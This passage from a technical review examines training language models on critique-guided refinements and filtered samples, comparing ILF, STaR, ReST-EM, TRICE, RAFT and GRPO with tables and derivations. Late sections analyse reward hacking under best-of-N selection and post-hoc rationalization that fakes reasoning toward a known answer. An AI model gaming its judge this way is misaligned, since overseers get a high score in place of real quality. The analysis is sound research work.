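The hints helped unevenly. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, they raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. With hints, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% after one round, whereas without them the model had to master each number length before it made progress on the next. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. The hints may have contributed nothing to this gain, because rationalized solutions covered just 0.5% of the training problems and the run with hints had ten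 extra rounds.

A hint also weakens the filter because it supplies the final answer that the filter checks, so bad reasoning can pass. A critique need not have this effect. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found in preliminary experiments that rationalization produced many more such solutions, and left it out of their method. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) turned it off for mathematics because it lowered performance.

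In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to write reasoning when given the answer, and measured one way this can fail. In one run, the KL divergence between its text and text written without seeing the answer was 0.61 for everything up to the final answer and 42.5 for the final answer itself. The model had learned to reason much as it would have without the answer and then insert the correct answer at the end. Telling a model not to use the answer may not help either, since *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that such instructions kept the text anchored to the answer. It proposes having the model write an abstract outline of the reasoning first.

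Researchers still sample reasoning with the answer in view because unaided sampling does badly on hard questions. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) gives this as a reason, and in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) a separate model reconstructs the thinking behind a given correct solution.

In ILF's code experiments, the filter still screens out broken programs, because the tests run the code and a critique can't make a broken function return the right values. The summary experiments are closer to rationalization, since the judge checks whether the refinement incorporates the same critique that the refiner was told to follow.

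### A common form and a more faithful sampler

Singh and colleagues fit most of these methods into the EM scheme that Scheurer and colleagues use for ILF, with the probability that an answer is "good" proportional to a function g(R) of its reward. An exponential g gives reward-weighted regression. Setting g(R) = R gives Singh and colleagues' own method, ReST-EM, which maximises the average of R(x, y) × log π(y|x) over answers from the previous round's policy. RFT is a single round of ReST-EM with rewards of 0 or 1. Expert iteration adds a search to the E-step, and ILF adds a critic and a refiner.

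In experiments with Google's PaLM 2 models, Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions for each mathematics problem and 64 for each programming problem, and kept at most 10 correct ones per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate. They started from the original model each time they fine-tuned. Continuing from the previous round's model gave similar results on the programming task used for training but worse results on HumanEval, a different programming task.

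They also compared human and machine solutions in equal numbers, with one of each for about 5,000 problems. The model learned more from its own correct solutions than from human-written ones, perhaps because its own were closer to what it already wrote. Scheurer and colleagues' KL measurements for summaries suggest that refinements written by a language model do not share this advantage, though one might expect them to.

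TRICE, Phan and colleagues' method, treats the reasoning z as a latent variable, meaning an unobserved step between the question and the final answer. It maximises the logarithm of the success rate,

log p(x) = log Σ π(z|x) correct(z),

where correct(z) is 1 if the reasoning ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise. The gradient is the average of ∇log π(z|x) over reasoning drawn from the posterior, π(z|x) correct(z)/p(x).

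To sample from that posterior, TRICE stores one piece of reasoning for each question. At every step the policy writes a new one, which replaces the stored one if it is correct. The policy then trains on the stored one, so a hard question keeps contributing to training between successes, even though each new success takes 1/p(x) attempts on average. This is a simple case of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way of sampling from a distribution that can't be sampled directly. An optional correction makes the newly written reasoning less likely when it is wrong, which reduces the noise in the gradient.

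Across 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, TRICE with the correction averaged 72.8%, compared with 62.0% for STaR and 64.6% for rejection sampling. On GSM8K it scored 74.7%, above STaR's 53.5% but below rejection sampling's 77.9%, so sampling the posterior more accurately didn't always produce a better model.

TRICE also suggests a different way to use critiques. It initially fills its memory with reasoning written under a prompt that may include the answer, then replaces this as the policy finds its own. A critique-guided refinement could similarly keep a hard prompt in the training data until the policy wrote a correct answer unaided, and then be removed. The critiques would get training started without permanently pulling the policy towards the refiner's habits.

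| Method | Proposal | Filter | Gradient for one prompt | Next round trains from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The policy | Correct final answer | Average of pass(y) × ∇log π(y) | No next round |
| Expert iteration | Tree search guided by the policy | None | Sum of each move's share of simulations × ∇log π(move) | New weights |
| STaR | The policy, then the policy with the answer shown | Correct final answer | pass(y) × ∇log π(y) for a single y | The original model |
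| ReST-EM | The policy | Correct answer or passing tests, at most 10 per problem | Average of R × ∇log π(y) | The original model |
| TRICE | The policy, with hinted reasoning at the start | Correct final answer, otherwise the stored reasoning | ∇log π(z) for the stored z | The current model, after every step |
| ILF | A refiner that sees the attempt and the critique | Highest score from the judge, or passing tests | ∇log π(y) for the stored refinement | The fine-tuned policy |

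These gradients give hard prompts very different weights. Since ∇p(x) equals p(x) × ∇log p(x), a question the policy solves 1% of the time has a hundredth of the weight in STaR that it has in TRICE. GRPO falls between the two. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it multiplies the ordinary policy gradient by roughly 1/√p on hard prompts, or 10 at p = 0.01.

ILF's habit of storing one answer per prompt has a benefit here. Suppose a policy writes 30 candidates for each of two prompts, one that it solves half the time and one that it solves 1% of the time. Keeping every success would give the easy prompt 50 times as many examples. Keeping one success per prompt, chosen at random, reduces this to about 4 to 1, because a batch for the hard prompt contains a success 26% of the time. *RL2ML* (2026) shows what an update of this kind maximises when the policy writes its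 own candidates. Averaging over the successes in a batch of N follows, on average, the gradient of

pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@N/N,

where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Choosing one success at random has the same average. As N grows, the sum's gradient approaches that of log p(x), which is TRICE's objective.

### What a critique adds

A filter can remove answers but can't add any, whereas a critique changes which answers turn up in the first place.

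If each sample succeeds with probability p, getting one success takes 1/p samples on average. That is 1,000 samples per kept example for a policy that succeeds 1 time in 1,000, and five for a refiner that succeeds 1 time in 5.

| Case | Success rate, policy | Success rate, refiner | Samples per kept example, policy | Samples per kept example, refiner | Batches of 30 with a success, policy | Batches of 30 with a success, refiner |
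|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt, useful critique | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 5 | 3% | 99.9% |
| Moderately hard prompt | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 96% | 99.9% |
| Easy prompt | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Hard prompt, critique ignored | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 3% |

The advantage nearly disappears when the policy already succeeds often, because a critique then saves less than one sample on average. It disappears entirely when the refiner ignores both the critique and the draft and writes what the policy would have written. ILF is then the same as rejection-sampling fine-tuning, except that it also pays annotators to write critiques. A refiner may also ignore the critique but benefit from seeing the draft, and then an instruction to try again would work as well. An experimenter can test for this by giving the refiner critiques written for other prompts. If its success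 rate doesn't fall, the critiques aren't helping.

Even a useful critique has to be worth its price. If a critique costs C and a sample costs c, including the cost of judging it, one critique per kept example is cheaper than brute force when

C < c × (1/p − 1/s),

where s is the refiner's success rate. In the first row of the table, the critique saves 995 samples. At $23, which was the cost of a critique and a hand-written repair together in the code study, it pays for itself only if a sample costs more than 2.3 cents. If samples cost a tenth of a cent, the break-even success rate is about 1 in 23,000. For short programs with automatic tests, it can therefore be cheaper to sample 1,000 times than to pay a person. Human critiques make more sense when the policy practically never succeeds, when answers are long, or when someone has to judge each answer by hand. A critique written by a language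 model costs far less, which makes it worthwhile on much easier prompts.

The refiner's data can also be cleaner. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 wrong programs passes the tests by luck. About half of the passing programs from a policy with a success rate of 0.001 would then be wrong, compared with 0.4% of those from a refiner with a success rate of 0.2. This assumes that the refiner's wrong programs are no more likely to pass the tests than the policy's, an assumption that fails in rationalization.

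It's hard to tell how large the advantage was in the code study. Chen and colleagues used tasks on which all 30 of the policy's attempts had failed, but a policy with a 9.5% success rate would fail 30 times in a row 5% of the time. The refiner succeeded about 1 time in 5, so it may have been only twice as good as the policy on some tasks and thousands of times better on others.

The limit on filtering also applies only to one prompt in one round. Training on problems the policy can solve may teach it to solve others, as when GPT-J progressed from shorter to longer additions without hints.

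### Filtered fine-tuning and policy gradients since 2025

Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO also train on the policy's own answers, but they learn from failures as well as successes and collect new samples throughout training. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that this helped surprisingly little. They compared GRPO with RAFT, a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that resamples in every iteration, using a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. RAFT++ adds clipped importance weights because the policy changes while it trains on a batch. Reinforce is the basic policy-gradient method, without GRPO's baseline.

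| Average over three mathematics benchmarks (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations and then slowed down. Training on successes alone had quickly made the policy's answers less varied, so it explored less. Xiong and colleagues also looked for the source of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce. On the LLaMA model, the largest gain came from dropping prompts on which every answer was wrong. GRPO does this automatically, because the advantages of those answers are all zero.

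The filtered method trailed GRPO, however, in a study where it sampled only once, as ILF did. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on at most 100 counting problems. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the untrained model wrote 192 solutions per problem. GRPO drew its samples from the model as it improved, and the total number was the same on two of the three prompt sets. On prompts of mixed difficulty, GRPO raised test accuracy from 67.3% to 78.8%, while the filtered method reached 69.6%. GRPO led by 8 to 11 points on all three sets, although Chaudhry had tuned only the filtered method. In a follow-up on one set, three rounds of sampling and fine-tuning recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap.

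Chaudhry's results come from one small model and one synthetic task, so the size of the gap may differ for other models and tasks. Besides the freshness of the samples, the two studies differ in other ways, notably the number of problems. Their results are compatible, though, if filtered fine-tuning needs frequent resampling to keep up.

Most of the difference in Chaudhry's experiment came from the hard problems. The filtered models scored between 23% and 30% on those, about the same as the untrained model, while the model trained with GRPO on mixed prompts scored 58%. About a third of the mixed prompts were hard, but they produced only 595 of the 7,961 solutions that passed the filter. Chaudhry didn't cap the number of solutions per prompt and notes that a cap might have narrowed the gap.

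Koh and colleagues found a similar imbalance in STaR. Over ten rounds, the model trained on some questions 10 to 13 times and on harder ones only once or twice. Their version, AdaSTaR, gives priority to questions it hasn't sampled recently and has seldom solved. It had the best accuracy on all six benchmarks tested and used 58.6% less computation on average than the most accurate alternative. Favouring hard questions on its own raised the rate of correct answers with flawed reasoning by 9%, so AdaSTaR mixes in easier questions while the model is weak. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) instead varies the number of samples per prompt, based on how often the model succeeds and how large the resulting gradients are. This made RAFT converge two to four times faster and also helped GRPO.

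ILF, as the 2023 papers ran it, shares two weaknesses with Chaudhry's filtered method. It collects its data once and learns only from successes. GRPO would probably be better on prompts that the policy sometimes solves. But GRPO, like the filtered method, can only work with answers that the policy writes. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, Chaudhry's untrained model solved 98% of them, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. GRPO had made occasional successes reliable without extending the range of problems the model could solve. Critiques have the most to offer on prompts like the five, out of 100 mixed training prompts, for which none of the 192 samples was correct. The filtered method had nothing to imitate on those prompts, and GRPO, which used only eight answers at a time, would seldom have had a success to learn from.

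## Do the experiments fit the formal account?

The 2023 experiments broadly fit the formal account. Refinements were better than first attempts, the judge's choices were slightly better than random ones, and models trained on the chosen refinements improved. How much of the improvement came from the critiques is less clear. Evidence is mixed for the papers' explanation that refinements make good training data because they resemble what the model already writes. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so the size of the gains may not carry over to current ones.

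### Were the refinements better than the first attempts?

The summarization experiments used 5,000 Reddit posts for training. To check the refinements themselves, Scheurer and colleagues had evaluators rank several kinds of summary for 500 other posts and counted a tie as half a win. Crowd workers also judged whether each summary addressed the critique's most important point.

| Summary | Preferred to the first attempt | Deals with the critique's main point |
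|---|---|---|
| Revised without a critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Revised with the critique, one of five at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Revised with the critique, judge's choice of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Written by a person from scratch | 83.2% | 74.0% |

The standard errors are about 2 points, so the refinements were clearly better than the first attempts. Revising without a critique gained 9 points over an even split, showing the model the critique added 4.5, and letting the judge choose added another 5. Scheurer and colleagues didn't have the judge choose among five first attempts or among five summaries revised without a critique, so we can't tell how much critiques add when the judge also selects the summary.

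Critiques made a larger difference in the 2022 workshop study, where revising without a critique brought no improvement (50.3%) and revising with one reached 60.5%. The researchers wrote critiques that explained how to improve each summary, whereas the hired annotators could write whatever they liked. The 2022 study was also much smaller, and the researchers judged the results themselves.

Chen and colleagues ran a more direct test on programs. Their benchmark, Mostly Basic Python Problems, has 974 tasks for beginners, and CodeGen-Mono failed all 30 attempts on about 321 of them. They gave the model its own failed program with either the matching critique or a critique of another program. With the matching critique, 2.0% of its repairs passed the tests, compared with 0.4% with the mismatched one. With ten tries per task, the rates were 13.8% and 4.0%. The model was therefore using the content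 of the critiques, though it rarely succeeded. Fine-tuning it on human repairs raised the rates with matching critiques to 19% for one try and 47% for ten.

### Did the judge choose well?

Human evaluators preferred the summary chosen by the prompted judge to a random one of the five refinements 56.0% of the time, with a standard error of 3 points. A perfect judge would score about 90% if no two refinements were equally good, because the random pick would also be the best one a fifth of the time, producing a tie.

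Choosing the longest refinement scored 65.0%. This probably worked because 77% of the critiques concerned missing information, and FeedME's first attempts averaged 29 tokens, compared with 41 for summaries written by people. Scheurer and colleagues called length a task-specific rule and kept the prompted judge, which could in principle work on other tasks. A reward model trained on 5,000 human comparisons also did no better than the length rule, scoring 63.3%.

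ILF takes τ to 0, so it keeps the highest-scoring summary even when the lead is tiny and the score is noisy. With a judge this weak, that summary is often not the best of the five, and the trained policy stays closer to the refiner's average output than the formula suggests.

### Did the improvement survive imitation?

The policy has to produce a good summary from the post alone. To test this, Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 175B separately on the 5,000 selected refinements, the first attempts, and human-written summaries. Evaluators compared the models' summaries of 698 new posts with human-written ones. A second group of rankings included some of the same model summaries alongside summaries from new methods. A dash marks a missing figure.

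| Model | Preferred to human summaries, first evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| FeedME, without fine-tuning | 22.5% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on first attempts | 27.3% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 trained on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3 trained on critiques and refinements | – | 26.1% |
| FeedME, best of 64 | – | 45.1% |
| ILF, best of 64 | – | 50.8% |

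ILF beat FeedME by 8.8 points, but training GPT-3 on FeedME's unrevised first attempts also produces more than half of that gap. Refining and selecting added the remaining 4 points. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so if the errors are independent, 4 points is a little under two standard errors of the difference, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

Scheurer and colleagues also conclude that ILF outperforms training on human summaries. ILF led by 2.4 points, about one standard error, in the first evaluation and by 0.6 points when evaluators ranked the same summaries again. The safer conclusion is that the two did about equally well. Even that is surprising, since people clearly preferred the human summaries to the refinements. The experimenters had also chosen the training settings to suit the human summaries, which should have put ILF at a disadvantage if the choice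 made any difference.

Matching human summaries would be more useful if critiques were much quicker to write than summaries. On average, annotators spent 183 seconds on a critique and 196 seconds on an ideal summary. Writing a summary from scratch would probably take longer, because each annotator wrote the summary last, after reading the post and criticising an attempt. Choosing between two summaries took only 62 seconds.

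Those cheaper comparisons also had a larger effect on the results. Scheurer and colleagues used them to train the reward model, which then picked the best of 64 summaries for each new post. This raised ILF from 36.0% to 50.8%, level with the human summaries. The same procedure reached 45.1% when applied to FeedME without ILF training. The two kinds of feedback therefore worked well together, though the procedure required generating 64 summaries for every one used.

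Training GPT-3 to write both a critique and a refinement of a FeedME draft did much worse than training it on the refinement alone. With only 100 examples, ILF scored 19.6%, the same as training on first attempts and below FeedME itself. The 2022 study, however, had found that 100 refinements were enough to beat FeedME.

FeedME rather than GPT-3 wrote the first attempts and refinements, so training GPT-3 on them also passed on some of FeedME's instruction tuning, which confounds all the summary results. The model trained on first attempts controls for this effect, so it is the fairest baseline for ILF.

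### Which working programs make good training data?

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen-Mono on the 78 working refinements and tested it on 100 new tasks, with 30 programs per task. They also trained it on other programs for the same 78 tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k programs works.

| Training programs | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| The benchmark's reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
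| InstructGPT's refinements, one example in its prompt | 19% | 55% |
| InstructGPT's refinements, two examples in its prompt | 25% | 59% |
| Human repairs of the model's programs | 33% | 68% |
| The refiner's repairs (ILF) | 36% | 68% |

The pass@10 figures are relevant to the claim that ILF produces diverse answers. A policy that had narrowed to one program per task would gain little from ten tries. ILF's pass@10 rose by nearly as much as its pass@1, so training on one program per task didn't narrow the policy in this way.

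With 100 test tasks, the standard error of a single score could be as large as 4.8 points. The 10-point gain over the original model is probably real, but the 3-point lead over the model trained on human repairs may be noise. ILF also had an advantage in the second comparison, because its refiner was trained on human repairs for 44 additional tasks, while the baseline was trained only on repairs for the other 78. A fairer baseline would have been trained on all 122.

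In the journal version, Chen and colleagues lead with the improvement from 22% to 36%, which compares ILF with training on the reference solutions. The relevant baseline for judging whether ILF improves a policy is the untrained model's 26%.

The formal account doesn't predict the spread in this table. The reference solutions, the human repairs and the refiner's programs all pass their tests, so they all have a reward of 1, and a policy that learned any of these sets perfectly would solve every training task. But the evaluation used new tasks. The derivation describes which distribution the policy fits for the prompts it trains on, but doesn't cover how well a given set of correct answers generalises to other prompts.

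The results with InstructGPT, the paper's name for a later version of FeedME, are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues conclude that human critiques are far better than InstructGPT's. In a sample of 50 failed programs, InstructGPT found nothing to fix in 14% and wrote something irrelevant about another 8%. But InstructGPT also wrote the refinements in this experiment, so the critic and the refiner changed together. They note that InstructGPT's refinements were often correct even when its critiques weren't, so the lower scores could come from its programming style as much as from its critiques.

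### Are refinements easier to learn?

Both papers suggest that refinements make good training data because they are close to what the model already writes. On this view, a model can imitate a slightly improved version of its own answer more easily than an expert's answer in an unfamiliar style. Chen and colleagues add that fine-tuning on refinements should require smaller weight changes.

The evidence is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. The three sets of programs had similar perplexity distributions, but the reference solutions included more programs with a perplexity above 100. The distribution for the human repairs resembled that for the refiner's output, as one would expect, because annotators had to edit the model's own program as little as possible. Those two sets also gave the best results, so starting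 from the model's own draft may matter more than whether a person or a model finishes the repair. But starting from the model's draft can't be enough for good results, because InstructGPT's refinements did that too.

The evidence from summaries is mixed. The next table gives the original GPT-3's loss per token on each kind of training summary, and how much training on them changed the model.

| Training summaries | Preferred to the first attempt | GPT-3's loss | KL(GPT-3‖trained model) | KL(trained model‖GPT-3) |
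|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempts | – | 1.19 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Refinements | 69.1% | 1.37 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Human summaries | 83.2% | 1.61 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The refinements were more likely under GPT-3 than the human summaries were, as the explanation requires. But training on refinements changed the model more than training on human summaries did, with a KL divergence about twice as large in one direction and five times as large in the other. If the refinements were close to the model's own distribution, training on them should have changed it less.

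The two findings can both be true because the loss includes both the forward KL divergence and the entropy of the texts, which measures how varied they are. Predictable data can therefore have a low loss and still require a large change in the model. Suppose the refinements for a prompt always give answer A, to which the model assigns a probability of 0.3. The loss is 1.20, and training has to raise that probability to 1. Now suppose that human answers are spread evenly over five options, and the model already gives each a probability of 0.2. The loss is higher, at 1.61, but the model doesn't have to change.

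The same problem affects another piece of evidence. Scheurer and colleagues found that the model trained on refinements had a lower loss on new refinements than the model trained on human summaries had on new human summaries. They infer that the first model came closer to its training distribution. That might be true, but people probably write more varied summaries than one language model does, and greater variety alone would raise the loss of even a perfect imitator.

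The KL figures also have weaknesses. Scheurer and colleagues calculated them from 64-token texts that the models wrote from an empty prompt, so the figures measure how training changed the models' general text, not their summaries. A mistake in the training settings may also have affected the figures. The loss included a small term for predicting the Reddit post itself, but in the runs with 1,000 examples the experimenters accidentally left it out for refinements and first attempts while keeping it for human summaries. If the KL figures come from those runs, training on ordinary posts may have kept the model trained on human summaries closer to the original model.

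Nearness also cannot fully explain ILF's results, because first attempts had the lowest perplexity of the three sets but produced the weakest of the trained summarisers. Plausibly, training data must be both good and learnable, and refinements offered a reasonable compromise. One could test this by training on several sets of refinements of equal quality but different perplexity, and measuring how much the policy's answers to real prompts change.

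### The same recipe with model-written critiques

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had already used the same kind of data in a much larger experiment, without human critics. A language model wrote both the critiques and the revisions used to train an assistant to be less harmful. The starting model had learned to be helpful but not to avoid harm. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then asked it to identify what was harmful in its answer and to rewrite the answer to remove the harm. The revised answer advised against getting into the wifi because doing so would invade the neighbour's privacy.

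The full procedure used about 183,000 prompts, mostly model-written, that were designed to provoke harmful answers. For each prompt, a model criticised and revised its own answer four times, each time following one of 16 principles chosen at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four steps, paired with the original prompts. To keep this model useful, they also trained it on ordinary helpful answers to about 135,000 other prompts.

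This is training on the refinement chain q without a judge. Better revisions get no extra weight, so the factor exp(R/τ) drops out and any improvement has to come from the chain. Crowd workers found the resulting model less harmful than the helpful model that had written the data, but also less helpful. It was more harmful than a model trained by reinforcement learning on human judgments of both helpfulness and harmfulness. Bai and colleagues intended this stage mainly as preparation for reinforcement learning, which then made the model considerably less harmful still.

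They also tested whether the critiques were necessary by asking for a revision directly. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first. For large models, the critique made almost no difference, and the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated even though its revisions were usually improvements. Similarly, revising summaries without a critique improved them. The large-model result also fits the Bayesian argument that a model can't learn much from critiques it could have predicted. The useful information was in the principle, which the revision request already stated.

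Each of the four rounds of revision made the responses less harmful but also less helpful, according to preference models trained on human judgments. The principles concerned only harm, so nothing in the revision process protected helpfulness. The added helpful answers had to make up for the loss.

### Tests on newer models

More recent experiments change the training method instead of repeating the 2023 studies. Among those on language, the closest to the 2023 studies is a 2026 comparison by Song and colleagues, in which imitating only the correct refinements did worse than methods that also learned from failed ones.

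*UniEvo-VL* (2026) reports a failure of the basic recipe in image generation. A single model generates an image from a prompt, critiques it and decides whether to accept it. If the model rejects the image, it uses the critique to rewrite the prompt and generates a second image from the same random noise. If it accepts the second image, the researchers pair that image with the original prompt as a training example, much as Chen and colleagues kept only failed first attempts and working repairs.

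None of the fine-tuning recipes tried on these pairs improved image generation. The paper calls these attempts preliminary, and image models train on a different loss from language models, so the result doesn't refute ILF. But it does show that a chain of critique, revision and acceptance doesn't guarantee useful training data. The cause could be the model's judgment of its own pictures, the fine-tuning, or the difficulty of producing the corrected picture from the original prompt. The paper's main method uses the second picture only to check that the critique helped, and does not train the model to copy it.

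## What does the account predict when the refiner or the judge is poor?

The effective target, q(y|x) exp(R/τ), is the product of a refiner term and a judge term, so a fault in either passes into the trained policy. If the refiner hardly ever writes a good answer to a prompt, the policy can't learn one from training. If the refiner's answers contain patterns that don't affect the judge's score, the policy learns those too. If the judge scores some bad answers too highly, picking the top-scoring answer selects them more often as the batch grows. Experiments support all three predictions, though the evidence for the second is the weakest, and the steepest declines from judge error came with much larger batches than ILF used.

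### Prompts the refiner can't repair

No weighting can recover an answer that the refiner never writes, and an answer with a probability far below 1/N will usually be missing from a batch of N.

If none of a prompt's refinements is good, a test suite rejects them all and the prompt drops out of the training set. Suppose the refiner succeeds 20% of the time on half of the prompts and 1% of the time on the other half. The harder half makes up 21% of the training set with 30 refinements per prompt, and 7% with five. A judge that only ranks refinements never rejects them all, so a prompt with no good refinement stays in the training set, paired with its highest-scoring bad answer.

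Before testing summaries, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether models could follow a correction at all. Each sentence contained up to ten offensive words, and the model had to remove up to three specific ones. A refinement counted as correct only if it matched the expected sentence exactly.

| Model size | GPT-3, correct | FeedME, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest version | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1 billion parameters | 1.7% | 2.2% |
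| 6.7 billion | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.8% |

Only the largest models followed the correction at a substantial rate, and even they failed on most sentences. Current models could probably do this task easily, but the same limit applies to tasks that are hard for them.

In the code experiments, the refiner's pass rate fell when critiques covered more bugs. Human critiques addressed 1.8 bugs on average, so a thorough critique often required more fixes than the refiner could make. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting such critiques into steps. Their data already excluded many hard tasks, because an annotation was usable only if the human repair passed the tests and changed less than half of the program. Only 195 of the roughly 321 failed tasks yielded a usable annotation.

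*DART-Math* (2024) shows the same tilt on a larger scale, without critiques. It examines a collection of synthetic solutions to mathematics problems, built by sampling answers and keeping the correct ones. The hardest problems were the largest group in the original set, but the collection left out more than half of them, and they supplied only 10.5% of the synthetic solutions. They were still solvable, since with enough tries models could find a correct answer for over 99% of problems in a related test set. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) also found fewer hard problems, along with shorter solutions, in self-generated data.

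A refiner can also make answers worse. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), people and language models reconsidered their own answers. When the task was rating film reviews, the second pass improved human performance by 17.8% but lowered every model's by 5.1% to 29.2%. On two less subjective tasks, the models' performance changed only slightly, sometimes improving and sometimes declining. With a refiner like this, ranking the refinements may not be enough, because all of them can be worse than the first attempt. Including the first attempt among the candidates would let an accurate judge keep it.

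### Habits that come along with the corrections

Selection preserves the relative frequencies of refinements that the judge scores equally, so the policy also learns the refiner's habits that don't affect the score. For example, if 30% of refinements end with a stock phrase that has no effect on the score, about 30% of the training examples will too. If the judge scores the phrase even slightly higher and the refinements are otherwise equal, choosing the best of five raises its share to 83%.

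Chen and colleagues' experiment with InstructGPT fits this prediction. Training on its critiques and repairs gave a pass@1 of 19% to 25%, compared with 36% for ILF. In a follow-up, they trained only on InstructGPT repairs that passed the tests, using up to 200 tasks. Scores rose modestly with more tasks but stayed below ILF's.

The refiner's style may not be the only cause, because the critiques also differed. In samples of 50, 36% of human critiques dealt with formatting, compared with 14% of InstructGPT's, which focused more on logic and recursion. The two sets of critiques may have led to repairs of different bugs.

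*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) provides a more visible case. It repeated Constitutional AI with Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model than the original study used. Zhang fine-tuned the model on 10,000 of its own revisions before preference training. The share of hostile prompts that drew harmful answers fell from 71% to 42%, and the average helpfulness score fell by 9.8%. But some answers now ended in a loop of thanking the user and offering more help.

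Zhang traced the loop to the revisions, many of which ended in strings of repeated emojis. No judge had screened the revisions, so the policy was fitting q itself, and it learned to repeat itself as well as to be less harmful. This diagnosis is plausible but untested, because Zhang didn't retrain on cleaned data. The final model repeated whole sentences rather than emojis, and the preference training may have contributed to the loop.

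Other flaws in a refiner are harder to notice. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) found that Llama-3.1 often identified an answer as harmful but revised it by adding a warning without removing the harmful content. A policy trained on such revisions would learn to do the same. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 mostly failed one step earlier, at identifying the harm. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), repeated refinement without a judge made answers wordier, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. Results were better when a judge rejected bad revisions.

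### Selecting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose that 5% of refinements are wrong but get the judge's highest score. If a batch of N refinements contains at least one of these, the chosen refinement will be wrong. The probability of this is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 23% for a batch of five and 96% for a batch of 64.

Such a judge can still be useful in small batches. Suppose 5% of refinements are wrong, with a true quality of 0, and the judge ranks them first. Another 20% are excellent, with a quality of 1, and the judge ranks them next. The remaining 75% are mediocre, with a quality of 0.5.

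| Batch size N | Chosen refinement is wrong | Average true quality | log N − (N − 1)/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.58 | 0 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.57 | 1.40 |
| 30 | 79% | 0.21 | 2.43 |
| 64 | 96% | 0.04 | 3.17 |

True quality peaks at a batch of four and falls back to near its starting point by ten, while the judge's average score rises throughout. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under some conditions on the scores, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. Steady improvement is therefore still possible if the judge is good enough.

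Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the rise and fall in accuracy with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a reward model that chose among up to 512 answers. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that large losses are also possible in theory. It constructs cases where the chosen answers fall short of the best policy by at least 0.17 × ε × √N, where ε is the judge's typical error and N is the number of answers it chooses from.

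ILF's batches of 5 and 30 were much smaller. Scheurer and colleagues used a batch of 64 when picking summaries from the trained model, and evaluators liked the chosen summaries about as well as human-written ones. The judge in that test can't have given most of its top scores to bad summaries. But that judge was a reward model trained on human comparisons, so the result doesn't show that the prompted judge that chose the training data was reliable.

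### How far selection can move the proposal

The last column of the table bounds the KL divergence of the chosen refinements from the refiner's own output. To derive it, rank all possible refinements by score, and let u be the share of the refiner's output that scores below a given one. For a single draw, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The highest of N draws has density N u^(N−1), and its divergence from the uniform distribution is

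∫ N u^(N−1) log[N u^(N−1)] du = log N − (N − 1)/N.

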